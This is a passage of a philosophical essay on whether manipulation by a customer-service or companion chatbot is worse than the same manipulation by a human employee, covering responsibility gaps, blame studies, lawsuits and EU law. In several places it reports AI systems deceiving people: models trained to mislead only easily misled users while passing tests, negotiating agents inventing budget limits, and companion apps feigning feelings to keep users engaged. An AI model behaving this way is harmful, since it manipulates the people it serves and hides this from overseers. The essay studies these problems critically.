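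The argument depends on a view of dignity as people's authority to make claims on each other. Ruth can tell Dave to stop, and he can recognise that she is entitled to say so, even if he ignores her. The published version, *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2026), concludes that people who show this kind of respect to a chatbot subtly fail to respect themselves, because the chatbot can't recognise their authority in return. The paper applies the argument to four uses of chatbots, including customer service.

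Clara's chat did differ from Ruth's in this way. If Clara apologised to the chatbot or explained why she was leaving, she was treating it as someone she could owe an explanation. But she would have done the same with a polite chatbot that cancelled her subscription at once. The objection therefore applies to any chatbot made to imitate a person, and doesn't by itself show that a chatbot's guilt trip is worse.

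It also seems harsh on Clara. Psychologists have found that people apply social rules to computers even when they know they are dealing with a computer, as Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) explain. This habit is hardly a failure of self-respect, and it gives us a better reason to criticise the companies that profit from it than the customers who have it.

Companion apps make the problem more acute because they can appear vulnerable themselves. Monti and colleagues each used the app Replika for about two weeks in September 2023 and kept a journal. The chatbots claimed to have emotions. One often said it missed its user and once declared its love, and one researcher wondered whether they had become the chatbot's therapist. We can't infer how most users feel from three researchers' impressions of an old system, but Monti and colleagues also cite a study of online discussions in which some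 Replika users put what they took to be the chatbot's needs before their own.

Those users behaved as if the vulnerability were mutual. They avoided hurting the chatbot, though it had nothing at risk that would give it a reason for similar restraint. Monti and colleagues call such technology dehumanising because it invites emotional engagement where reciprocity is "structurally impossible". A friend can fake distress too, but may later really need sympathy, and may give some in return. With an app that can do neither, there is no such relationship to weigh against the deception.

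### Chatbots that give in

Chatbots can be influenced. Clara might persuade hers to cancel the subscription or give her three months free. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the models dropped the answer they had been told to defend in 8% of conversations when it was false, but in only one of 1,467 when it was true. They were also more likely to drop a false answer if the other person disagreed with it from the start.

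Nearly half of these concessions involved a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The starter reaches half its tenth-day size on the ninth day, but the model had to argue for the fifth, and it conceded more than half the time. All the concessions came from GPT-4.5. The newer GPT-5 made none. The researchers had dropped the questions that caused most concessions, but they think GPT-5 may be better at following instructions. If so, chatbots could become less likely to concede to their targets as the technology improves.

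A chatbot's openness to argument gives its target some power, but it doesn't make the chatbot vulnerable. As far as anyone knows, GPT-4.5 lost nothing that mattered to it when it admitted that the answer was the ninth day. Clara gets to leave, just as she would if Dave had changed his mind, but she can't make the chatbot sorry.

That could change if an AI system had interests of its own. If it really suffered when users left, a plea to stay might be an honest appeal to their sympathy. Greenspan's compensatory excuse might also apply. Bowers suggests that prisoners' manipulation can be a quiet way to resist a system that has taken away their normal freedom, and an AI with needs but no open way to meet them would be in a similar position. But the AI's suffering wouldn't excuse the company. A company that built a system to suffer whenever a customer cancelled, so that customers would feel guilty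 about leaving, would have wronged both the system and the customers.

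## Who answers for manipulation by an AI

Suppose Ruth and Clara both go back to the chat window to complain after finally cancelling. Ruth gets Dave again, and he could explain why he sent the six messages and apologise sincerely. Clara gets the chatbot, which will probably apologise faster and more politely than Dave. It will then send the same six messages to the next customer who wants to leave, unless someone changes its instructions.

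Clara seems worse off than Ruth at this point. But the complaint comes months after the guilt trip, so it isn't obvious that it can affect how wrong the guilt trip was.

### What a manipulator owes the victim

A person who manipulates someone normally owes her an explanation, an apology and some repair of the damage, and she can fairly resent him. Clara can get some of this as easily as Ruth can. The company can refund her £36 and, because it wrote the script, tell her what the messages were for. If the chatbot had come up with the messages itself, an explanation would be harder to get, since she would have little reason to trust the chatbot's own account.

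According to Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), someone who asks for forgiveness admits that his action showed an attitude the other person could properly resent, and gives up that attitude for the future. Dave can do both when he apologises. If the chatbot never had an attitude towards Clara, it has nothing to admit or give up. But the company can guarantee the chatbot's future behaviour better than Dave can guarantee his own, because it can delete the script, while he may slip back into old habits.

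Resentment also depends on the attitude behind an injury. In Strawson's example, a man who treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you may hurt you as much as one who does it out of contempt, but you will resent the second man in a way you don't resent the first. Strawson distinguishes two kinds of plea that soften resentment. "He didn't know" changes how we see the injury, though we still treat the man as a responsible person. "He's only a child" changes how we see the person, and we tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, thinking about how to manage, train or avoid him. If we see someone only in this way, we can at most "pretend to quarrel" with him.

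Strawson was writing about people, but the objective attitude seems right for a customer service chatbot. Clara can block it, report it or look for the words that make it let her go, but she can't really quarrel with it.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall gives accountability an even larger role. A review of his book *The Second-Person Standpoint* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups. If the order is valid, a private who refuses has not only made a mistake but also, in some sense, wronged the sergeant, who had the authority to demand the push-ups. Darwall thinks all moral obligation works like this, although the demand often comes from the moral community as a whole and nobody has to say it aloud. Anyone who makes such a demand presupposes that the other person can recognise her authority to make it and could demand the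 same of himself.

As van der Rijt and colleagues argue, a chatbot can't recognise such authority. On Darwall's account, we are obliged to do only what others could blame us for not doing. If the chatbot isn't accountable to anyone, it had no obligation to Clara and didn't wrong her, so its guilt trip wasn't a worse wrong than Dave's. Any wrong she suffered came from the company, which does have obligations and can answer to her.

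### The responsibility gap

That won't help Clara if nobody at the company is responsible either. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for situations in which nobody has enough control over a machine to take responsibility for what it does. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the idea to crimes by AI agents, and a similar argument covers manipulation:

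1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it.
2. Nobody can predict or control exactly what a learning system will do.
3. The system can't be responsible for its own actions.
4. So when a learning system manipulates someone, nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought that society must either ban such machines or live with the gap. Later writers disagree about how serious the gap is. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides them into fatalists, who think nothing can close it; deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope with it; and people in between. Some of those in between suggest that humans can take vicarious responsibility for machines.

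With the original script there is no gap, because the company wrote every message. The argument matters only for the version without a script.

Even then, the first premise is too demanding. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) use a weaker standard, under which people are responsible for harm that a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen and taken steps to prevent. A company can be responsible under this standard without knowing what its chatbot will say in any particular conversation.

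They compare chatbots with novels and video games. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of more suicides among young men, apparently because they identified with its hero. Goethe had chosen every word, but he couldn't watch people read the book or change the copies they had bought. The makers of online games have more control after release. Riot Games, for instance, used data about players to detect abuse in *League of Legends* and intervene. A chatbot company can monitor individual conversations as they happen and change the chatbot while people are using it. When Replika's chatbots sexually harassed users, the company updated them to reduce erotic role play. So a chatbot company can have more responsibility than a novelist for the effects of its product, even though it has less control over each sentence.

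Voinea and colleagues also blame companies for design choices that blur the line between fiction and reality. If a companion app tells a user that it missed her when she didn't write yesterday, it appeals to the obligations that people who care about each other normally have. A company that builds such an app can expect some users to feel they owe the app their time.

This reply works well against the course company. Anyone who tells a salesman to keep customers and sets no limits can foresee that he may pressure them, and the same is true of a chatbot. But Voinea and colleagues are responding to suicides and acts of violence, which a company would immediately recognise as harm. A successful guilt trip appears in the company's figures as a customer who stayed, so the company could store every conversation and never feel any need to read one. That is a poor excuse, because the company had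 the conversations and a reason to suspect that the chatbot was pressuring customers.

A careful company has a better excuse. The models that Williams and colleagues trained learned to mislead only the few users who were easily misled, and passed standard tests. Voinea and colleagues accept that companies can't foresee every risk. If a company tested its chatbot thoroughly, read a sample of conversations and still missed this kind of manipulation, perhaps nobody would be to blame for what happened to the first customers. If a human employee had manipulated them, at least the employee would be to blame. So there can be responsibility gaps, but they last only until the company finds out about the manipulation or should have found out.

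It can also be hard to divide responsibility. The course company may have built its chatbot on another firm's model, and each firm can blame the other. In *No One to Blame* (2026), one AI practitioner says that you can trace a fault in ordinary software to a specific line of code, but that you can't do this with AI systems because they are probabilistic. But being unable to tell which firm was at fault doesn't mean that neither was.

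*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers AI systems that have no identifiable owner. A scammer might set up an AI agent to befriend lonely people and ask them for money, pay for a year of computing, and then die. He is responsible for what the agent does after his death, but no one can hold him to account. The paper recommends finding ways to hold the AI, or some entity associated with it, accountable. That might recover the victims' money, but it wouldn't get them a meaningful apology.

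### Can a missing answer make the act worse?

Suppose two drivers carelessly knock down cyclists. One stops, calls an ambulance and pays for the bicycle, and the other drives away. The second driver has behaved much worse because he also left the cyclist without help, but knocking the cyclist down was no worse than what the first driver did. Similarly, if the company answers Ruth's complaint and ignores Clara's, it wrongs Clara a second time, but the guilt trip she complained about was still no worse than the one Ruth complained about.

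The way apologies work supports this view. When Dave apologises in June for what he did in March, his apology doesn't make the act less wrong. If it did, a good enough apology would leave him with nothing to apologise for. It is hard to see, then, how failing to apologise could make the act more wrong.

But the company already knew that its chatbot couldn't answer for itself when it chose to use one. Consider two landlords who each wrongly keep a tenant's deposit. One does it in his own name, and the other does it through a shell company with no assets, which he set up beforehand so that his tenant would have nobody worth suing. The second landlord seems to have treated his tenant worse from the moment he took her money, even before she tried to sue, because he had already arranged to leave her without a remedy.

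A firm can do the same thing with people. Suppose the course company hires an anonymous contractor who works under false names, keeps no transcripts and disappears after six months, so that the company can deny knowing about any guilt trips. If he sends Ruth her six messages, the company has treated her worse than if Dave had sent them, even though the contractor is a human being who could explain himself and apologise if anyone could find him. Customers are much better placed to get an answer from a company that uses a chatbot under its own name, saves every transcript and pays refunds.

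So choosing a sender who can't answer can make the deployer's act worse, but only if the deployer leaves the victim no other way to get an answer. This applies equally to a contractor and a chatbot, so a defender of parity would add it to the things that must be the same in both cases. The deployer's reasons matter too. The landlord wanted to escape his tenant's claim, whereas a company may choose a chatbot only because it is cheap and forget to provide a way to complain.

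A critic might reply that even when the company behaves well afterwards, Clara can get an apology only from the company, while Ruth can also get one from Dave. But the second apology is due only because a second person did something wrong, as with the secretary who typed the cruel letter. Anyone who counts the missing apology against the chatbot should also count in its favour that it had no contempt for Clara.

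Having nobody to answer for the manipulation may instead affect only blame. That doesn't fit the second landlord's case, because his tenant has lost a remedy as well as a deposit. It fits the careful company's case better, since its chatbot damaged Clara's reasoning just as Dave damaged Ruth's, but perhaps only Dave deserves blame. One could go further and say that if nobody did anything they shouldn't have, Clara was unlucky rather than wronged. On that view, a true responsibility gap would make manipulation by an AI less wrong than the same manipulation by a person, even though the victim would have nobody to turn to.

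### How people assign blame

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, ran eight studies with more than 3,900 participants. In most of them, people read about a technology company that hired almost no women because either a human resources specialist or an algorithm had given women's applications low ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, people's outrage averaged 73 when the specialist had given the ratings and 61 when the algorithm had. The difference seemed to arise because people thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice.

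People excused the company less readily. One study measured outrage at the company before and after participants learned about the discrimination. Outrage rose by 49 points when the company had used a specialist and by 41 when it had used an algorithm. But people already disliked the use of an algorithm, so afterward they were about equally outraged at both companies (60 and 65, not a significant difference). In another study, participants who judged two discriminating companies side by side were slightly less negative about the one that used an algorithm.

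The participants in the last study, all men, judged whether the company was legally liable. Their average agreement that it was liable was 67 for the specialist and 49 for the algorithm. However, Bigman and colleagues had told them that the lawsuit required proof of intentional prejudice. Someone who doubts that an algorithm can be prejudiced might reasonably agree less in the algorithm's case without thinking that the women had any less to complain about.

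Stuart and Kneer's *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) is more useful for the parity argument because it measured judgements of wrongness and blame separately. Its 513 participants read about "Jarvis", an employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions, who uses a fertiliser that pollutes the local groundwater. In some versions Jarvis knew about the pollution. In some a dry season made many people ill, and in others a rainy season prevented any harm. Judgements of wrongness depended mainly on whether Jarvis knew, and hardly at all on what Jarvis was. But when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company, and less than they blamed the robot when no one was harmed.

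That last result is strange, since people usually blame someone more when things turn out badly. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that when an AI causes real harm, people start looking for a human who is responsible. If so, people are trying to close a responsibility gap themselves.

Some evidence separates wrongness from blame less clearly. *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors Across Moral Foundations* (2022) adapted 18 stories of human wrongdoing by making the culprit an artificial agent. People blamed the artificial agents less, but were also more likely to say the agents' actions weren't wrong.

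None of these experiments tested manipulation, so the results may not carry over. People can doubt that an algorithm is prejudiced, but a company's reason for guilt-tripping customers is obvious whether a person or a chatbot sends the messages. In another study by Bigman and colleagues, people were as outraged by an algorithm's discrimination as by a human's when they read that the algorithm came from a firm known for treating women badly. Customers may react the same way to a manipulative chatbot if they see the company's greed behind it.

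The experiments also show only what people judge, and a majority can be wrong about what Clara can fairly complain about. But even if the majority is wrong, the company risks less by using a chatbot if customers are less angry when one manipulates them, and that gives it another reason to replace Dave.

### Suing the company

Courts have to decide who pays even though philosophers haven't agreed on whether an AI can have intentions. As *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains, the law on civil wrongs treats an AI system as an object. Like a dog that bites someone, the system can't be liable for the harm it does, so its owners, makers or users have to answer for that harm.

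The best-known case so far is *Garcia v. Character.AI*, which followed the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had become intensely attached to a chatbot. According to the complaint, as described in Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* (2026), he increasingly relied on the chatbot for emotional support and withdrew from other relationships, and it did not direct him to help when he wrote about suicide. The lawsuit alleged that the companies had released a product that was foreseeably dangerous to vulnerable users, especially minors, without adequate safeguards. It did not allege that the chatbot meant to harm him.

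The defendants replied that the chatbot was a neutral tool for users' creative expression and that its messages were protected speech. In 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case on those grounds. It focused on how the companies had designed the chatbot and whether they should have known that users could become dependent on it, and didn't treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive. The ruling allowed the case to continue without deciding whether the claims were true.

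Other suits also target design. One alleges that the games company Roblox used social pressure and unpredictable rewards to get users addicted. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court held that the algorithm's recommendation of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" to a user was TikTok's own conduct. By the same reasoning, the fifth message would be the course company's conduct whether Dave or the chatbot sent it.

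Gervais and Nay want courts to go further and treat some behaviour by AI systems as intentional, without making the systems legal persons. They argue that legal intent has never depended only on what was in someone's mind. In a 1954 case, a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict companies of crimes that require intent, although companies have no minds.

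Under their proposal, a court would consider how independently the system acted, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour was to explain, and where the company had used it. The more of these features it had, the stronger the case for treating its actions as intentional. The people and companies behind it would then be responsible, much as employers are liable for what their staff do at work. A company that gives a chatbot a broad instruction takes on the risk of how the chatbot carries it out.

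Gervais and Nay had AI agents negotiate contracts with each other 100 times to show that this risk is foreseeable. The agents regularly bluffed without being told to, for example by inventing budget limits. A company that knows this and still uses such an agent to bargain with customers can't claim to be surprised when it misleads them.

Under Gervais and Nay's approach, a court could treat an AI system's behaviour as intentional in a civil case but not in a criminal one, and the system would have no rights or liabilities of its own. They offer these limits in answer to the objection that a system is effectively a legal person once courts attribute intent to it. They oppose legal personhood partly because it could let companies shift blame onto a machine that nobody can meaningfully punish.

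Criminal law is harder to adapt because it normally requires a guilty mind. Gervais and Nay suggest looking for one in the decision to release the system. Someone who knows that a system poses a serious and unjustifiable risk and releases it anyway may be reckless, even without foreseeing the exact harm. Refusing to test the system would be no defense, since courts can treat wilful ignorance as knowledge.

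This seems a sensible way to decide who pays. It wouldn't show that the chatbot really intended anything, but it doesn't need to. It would also help when a company can't explain why its own system behaved as it did, because Gervais and Nay would let the court hold that against the company.

Clara may still get nothing, because hardly anyone sues over £36. That is also true of Ruth, so it doesn't make the two acts unequal. But a company that takes £36 from each of thousands of people has little to fear from individual lawsuits.

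## Whether rules should be stricter for AI than for people

A regulator could help Clara where a lawsuit can't, by banning the six messages outright. Whether the ban should also cover Dave depends on more than whether he and the chatbot acted equally wrongly. As Quinn's example of the police suggested, equal wrongs don't always call for equal rules, and one reason is that rules have drawbacks.

A rule against emotional pressure could work well for chatbots and badly for friends, even though a manipulative message is equally wrong from either. Suppose the rule stops 80% of manipulative messages but also 10% of sincere ones. If 50 of every 1,000 emotional appeals between friends are manipulative, the rule stops 40 of those and 95 sincere ones. If 900 of every 1,000 appeals from chatbots that handle cancellations are manipulative, it stops 720 of those and only 10 sincere ones. Enforcing the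 rule among friends would also require reading their private correspondence.

These figures are invented, and Dave isn't Ruth's friend. If the company's staff send manipulative messages as often as its chatbot does, the same reasoning supports a rule for companies. A special rule for AI would require some relevant difference between the chatbot and Dave.

### Tarsney's case for stricter standards

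Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, observes that people tolerate a lot of mild deception from each other. A lawyer may tell the jury she is confident in her client's innocence when she isn't, and a carmaker may advertise its safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more credible one. Tarsney thinks the damage is manageable because people expect such deception and can allow for it, and because they are similar enough in ability that nobody gains too much from it.

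AI systems might do more harm than people with equally mild manipulation, partly because of their scale. They may also become extremely persuasive without breaking any ordinary standard of honesty, and people may rely on them too much to notice the manipulation. Tarsney admits to trusting navigation apps so blindly that an app could easily choose a route past particular billboards.

Ordinary standards also tend to depend on what the speaker believed and intended, which is hard to establish for an AI system. If a political campaign uses one to write a different text message to every voter, some messages may be misleading without anyone on the staff knowing.

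All these reasons concern what would happen if AI systems followed the lax rules that people follow, not how badly the chatbot treated Clara.

### The semi-ideal test

Tarsney also proposes a test that doesn't depend on intentions. Under this test, an AI's statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move someone's behaviour further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. In those conditions, she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity, such as what is on the public internet, and has had enough time to think about it.

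Tarsney's test doesn't require the user to reason well or believe what she reads. He keeps the conditions modest so that researchers could put people in roughly those conditions and find out what they would endorse. A test based on what is really true or good would require a developer or regulator to decide that for everyone. Such a test might even favour a chatbot that hid evidence about vaccine side effects so that people reached the right conclusion about vaccines overall.

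Clara would have cancelled if the chatbot had left her alone. Its messages fail Tarsney's standard if she would still think it better to cancel after a quiet week comparing courses and working out how many lessons she would really take, because they pushed her towards an option that she herself considers worse. Dave's messages fail it for the same reason. The standard is stricter for AI only because Tarsney proposes it only for AI.

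The word "tends" also helps with the case of Meera, who read all six messages and cancelled anyway, because a message can tend to keep people paying even though it didn't work on her.

However, the test covers many statements that nobody would normally call manipulative. If a chatbot makes an honest mistake about which plan is cheapest and the customer picks the wrong one, its answer has moved her away from the choice she would endorse. Tarsney accepts stretching the concept this far because the aim is to protect people from AI systems, not to describe how we use the word. But we can't use a test that treats honest mistakes as manipulation to decide whether Clara was wronged.

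It also misses some cases. The messages shamed Nadia into staying, and by August she was speaking good Spanish. If she would have endorsed staying after a week's reflection, the messages don't count as manipulation, although they worked on her just as they worked on Clara. Tarsney accepts this result too, and criticises Kenton and colleagues for focusing on whether an influence bypasses deliberation. Anyone who thinks process harm matters in itself will want a further rule against process harm.

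The over-reach would be more worrying if every failure led to a fine. Tarsney mainly proposes milder measures, partly because testing a single model on real people would take thousands of hours of work. Other AI systems would add context to misleading statements, and AI-generated content would come with a record of the model, the prompt and the full original output. Clara could then have read the company's instruction to send the same six messages to everyone who tried to leave. Reading it might not have relieved her shame, but a journalist could have used it. A regulator could also make the company publish Dave's script.

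### Strictness costs less for machines

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) made an earlier case for separate standards, when AI-written text was still fairly rare. It covered falsehood, not manipulation in general, and proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the time should have recognised as too likely to be false.

Besides the gaps in accountability, one argument for stricter rules is that they would probably have fewer drawbacks for AI than for people. AI systems might be able to meet standards that people can't. People may care less about protecting a machine's right to lie, and may find harsh penalties more acceptable when a machine is the one lying. Monitoring AI systems could also be cheaper, since much of the checking could be automatic.

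Dave would hate working under a program that read every word he typed and punished each exaggeration, but as far as anyone knows, the chatbot wouldn't mind. This is a good reason to treat them differently, regardless of whose lies are worse. The lower cost of monitoring a chatbot is a less convincing reason here, because Dave types into the same chat window and a program can check his transcripts at the same cost. The difference in cost matters more for what people say to each other in shops or at home.

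A rule against falsehoods would do little for Clara anyway. The claim that her study group will feel let down may be false, but most of the other messages are questions, or reminders that could be true. Evans and colleagues suggest that users could ask a truthful AI whether an impartial auditor would find its last statement misleading. Tarsney replies that users may not think to ask, or may not get the chance. Clara probably wouldn't think to ask while defending herself against the charge of being a quitter.

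Evans and colleagues also worry that political interests could capture whoever judges what is true and use the standards for censorship or propaganda. They would therefore target only egregious untruths and leave AI systems free to propose unconventional views. The danger seems at least as great for a body that judges what is manipulative, since people tend to call campaigns they dislike manipulative.

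### A double standard?

Ruth, who lost just as much as Clara, could object that a rule for chatbots wouldn't protect her. When we compare a companion app with a friend, a good answer is that a rule for the app would be less of a burden on people. A friend who sulks when you leave the pub shouldn't be fined, but fining an app for similar behaviour would burden its users little and wouldn't require anyone to police their friendships.

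It is a poor answer to Ruth. Banning the company's script would take nothing from Dave that is worth protecting, and the regulator could fine the company instead of him. The company could also easily evade a rule that covered only chatbots, by having an AI system write the messages and paying Dave to press "send". So I think the objection succeeds when companies manipulate customers, and the rule should forbid the tactic whether a person or an AI uses it.

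Strict rules could also prevent some helpful influence. A chatbot might no longer be allowed to tell a nervous learner that almost everyone makes her mistake, or to nag Nadia to practise when she has asked it to. Both would often pass the semi-ideal test, since the learner and Nadia might well endorse the results. Another solution is to make exceptions for consent. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted the EU's AI Act to allow subliminal techniques in approved therapy if the patient gave specific informed consent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) urged caution about this exemption because the European Medicines Agency didn't regulate digital therapies.

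Finally, rules for AI would not stop con artists or abusive partners, but this is a weak objection. Banning lead in petrol was worth doing even though it did nothing about lead in paint. The objection would be stronger if the rules led companies to go back to manipulating people through their staff.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU already has a ban on manipulation that applies only to AI. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act forbids companies to sell or use an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

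1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
3. They do so by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or to others.

The Act doesn't define "purposefully manipulative". In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets it as covering techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. A technique can qualify even if people are aware of it, as long as they can't control or resist its effect, so a guilt trip could count. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the original proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques, and that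 the European Parliament pushed for the wider wording.

Suppose Clara is one of the course company's customers in the EU. The script shows that the company's objective was to change her decision. Even without the script, the effect on her would be enough, because the Commission thinks the ban can apply when no human intended the manipulation. But if the manipulation is incidental and the provider took suitable precautions, the system isn't using a "purposefully manipulative" technique.

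It is less clear whether the messages appreciably impaired Clara's ability to decide. She knew the price and could leave at any time, but the company had shamed her and perhaps misled her about her study group. Authorities would normally consider how the messages would affect an average person in the targeted group, but if the system had tailored the messages to Clara, authorities could consider the effect on her in particular.

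The company would almost certainly escape the ban because of the last condition, significant harm. Losing £36 and feeling ashamed for a while is hardly significant. The Commission considers the number of people affected relevant, but it also says the effects on individuals should be significant in each case. If so, taking £36 from 12,000 people a day still wouldn't break the ban. The Commission wants authorities to read the ban narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines.

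Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely. That list doesn't include a fear of letting people down. The Parliament's 2023 version, which Franklin and colleagues quote, might have covered it because it also included people's "known or predicted personality traits".

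Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that the Act is unlikely to prevent gradual harm, such as a therapy chatbot deepening someone's low mood over months of seemingly insignificant conversations. The Commission does recognise in its guidelines that psychological harm can accumulate, and gives the example of a companion app that makes users dependent. Even so, it would be hard to prove that a chatbot caused the harm.

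According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the guidelines aren't binding. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that enforcement of the bans would begin on that date, shared between the EU's AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

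Since August 2026, chatbots have also had to tell users that they are talking to an AI. The company's notice that either an employee or a chatbot may answer would probably no longer be enough. Dave does not have to say that he is human. Krook doubts that these labels prevent manipulation and cites evidence that they can even increase people's trust in a system.

### Consumer law and human traders

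Article 5 doesn't apply to Dave, however much harm he does. But EU consumer law covers much of what Article 5 leaves out. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids traders to use misleading or aggressive practices, whether they act through staff or software. According to the European Commission, a practice only has to be likely to change an average consumer's decision about a purchase. Nobody has to prove significant harm. Even accurate information can be misleading if the trader presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision.

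The six messages are therefore much more likely to break consumer law than the AI Act, and consumer law treats Ruth and Clara alike. The AI Act adds heavier fines for the worst cases and applies outside commerce. If an extremist group used a chatbot to talk lonely people into violence, the Act's ban could apply even though the group sold nothing. A human recruiter who did the same would fall outside both laws, though he might be breaking criminal law.

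In November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the Act would forbid traders to design or run their online interfaces in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. That would presumably include a chat window, whether a person or an AI is typing. If Dave telephoned Ruth instead, only the general rules on unfair practices would apply. The new ban therefore distinguishes between online and offline selling, not between AI and people. The Parliament and the EU's member governments have yet to take positions on the proposal.

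| | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Directive of 2005 | Proposed Digital Fairness Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must obey | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Traders | Traders |
| Must significant harm be likely? | Yes | No | No |
| Highest fines | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In cross-border cases, a national maximum of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned | 6% of worldwide turnover in cases the Commission handles |
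| Whose chat it could cover | Clara's | Ruth's and Clara's | Ruth's and Clara's |

### A right that doesn't depend on the source

*The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (Sunstein, 2025) starts with the person being manipulated rather than the manipulator. Sunstein thinks everyone has a moral right not to be manipulated, on both the Kantian and the welfarist grounds described earlier. Neither ground depends on what kind of thing the manipulator is, so Ruth and Clara have the same right.

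The welfarist ground relies on the idea that people usually know more about their own lives than the outsiders who would choose for them. It can still apply to a chatbot that has learned a great deal about someone from years of her messages, because the chatbot may not be using that information to work out what is best for her. The course company's chatbot would use it to keep Clara paying.

Sunstein is more cautious about a legal right, because a law against manipulation in general could easily be too vague or too broad. It would probably be better to start by banning the worst practices, on the principle that some manipulators are thieves. The law against theft protects people from being robbed by force or by lies, and Sunstein would extend it to some manipulation. On this view, the company's offence would be taking £36 from each woman, whether it used an employee or a chatbot.

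For subscriptions, a simpler rule may be enough. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, Sunstein criticises companies that make it effortless to sign up and exhausting to cancel. A law could require companies to show a working "cancel" button before any attempt to change the customer's mind. Ruth and Clara could both have cancelled before reading the first message, and no court would have had to decide what manipulation is or whether a chatbot can intend it.
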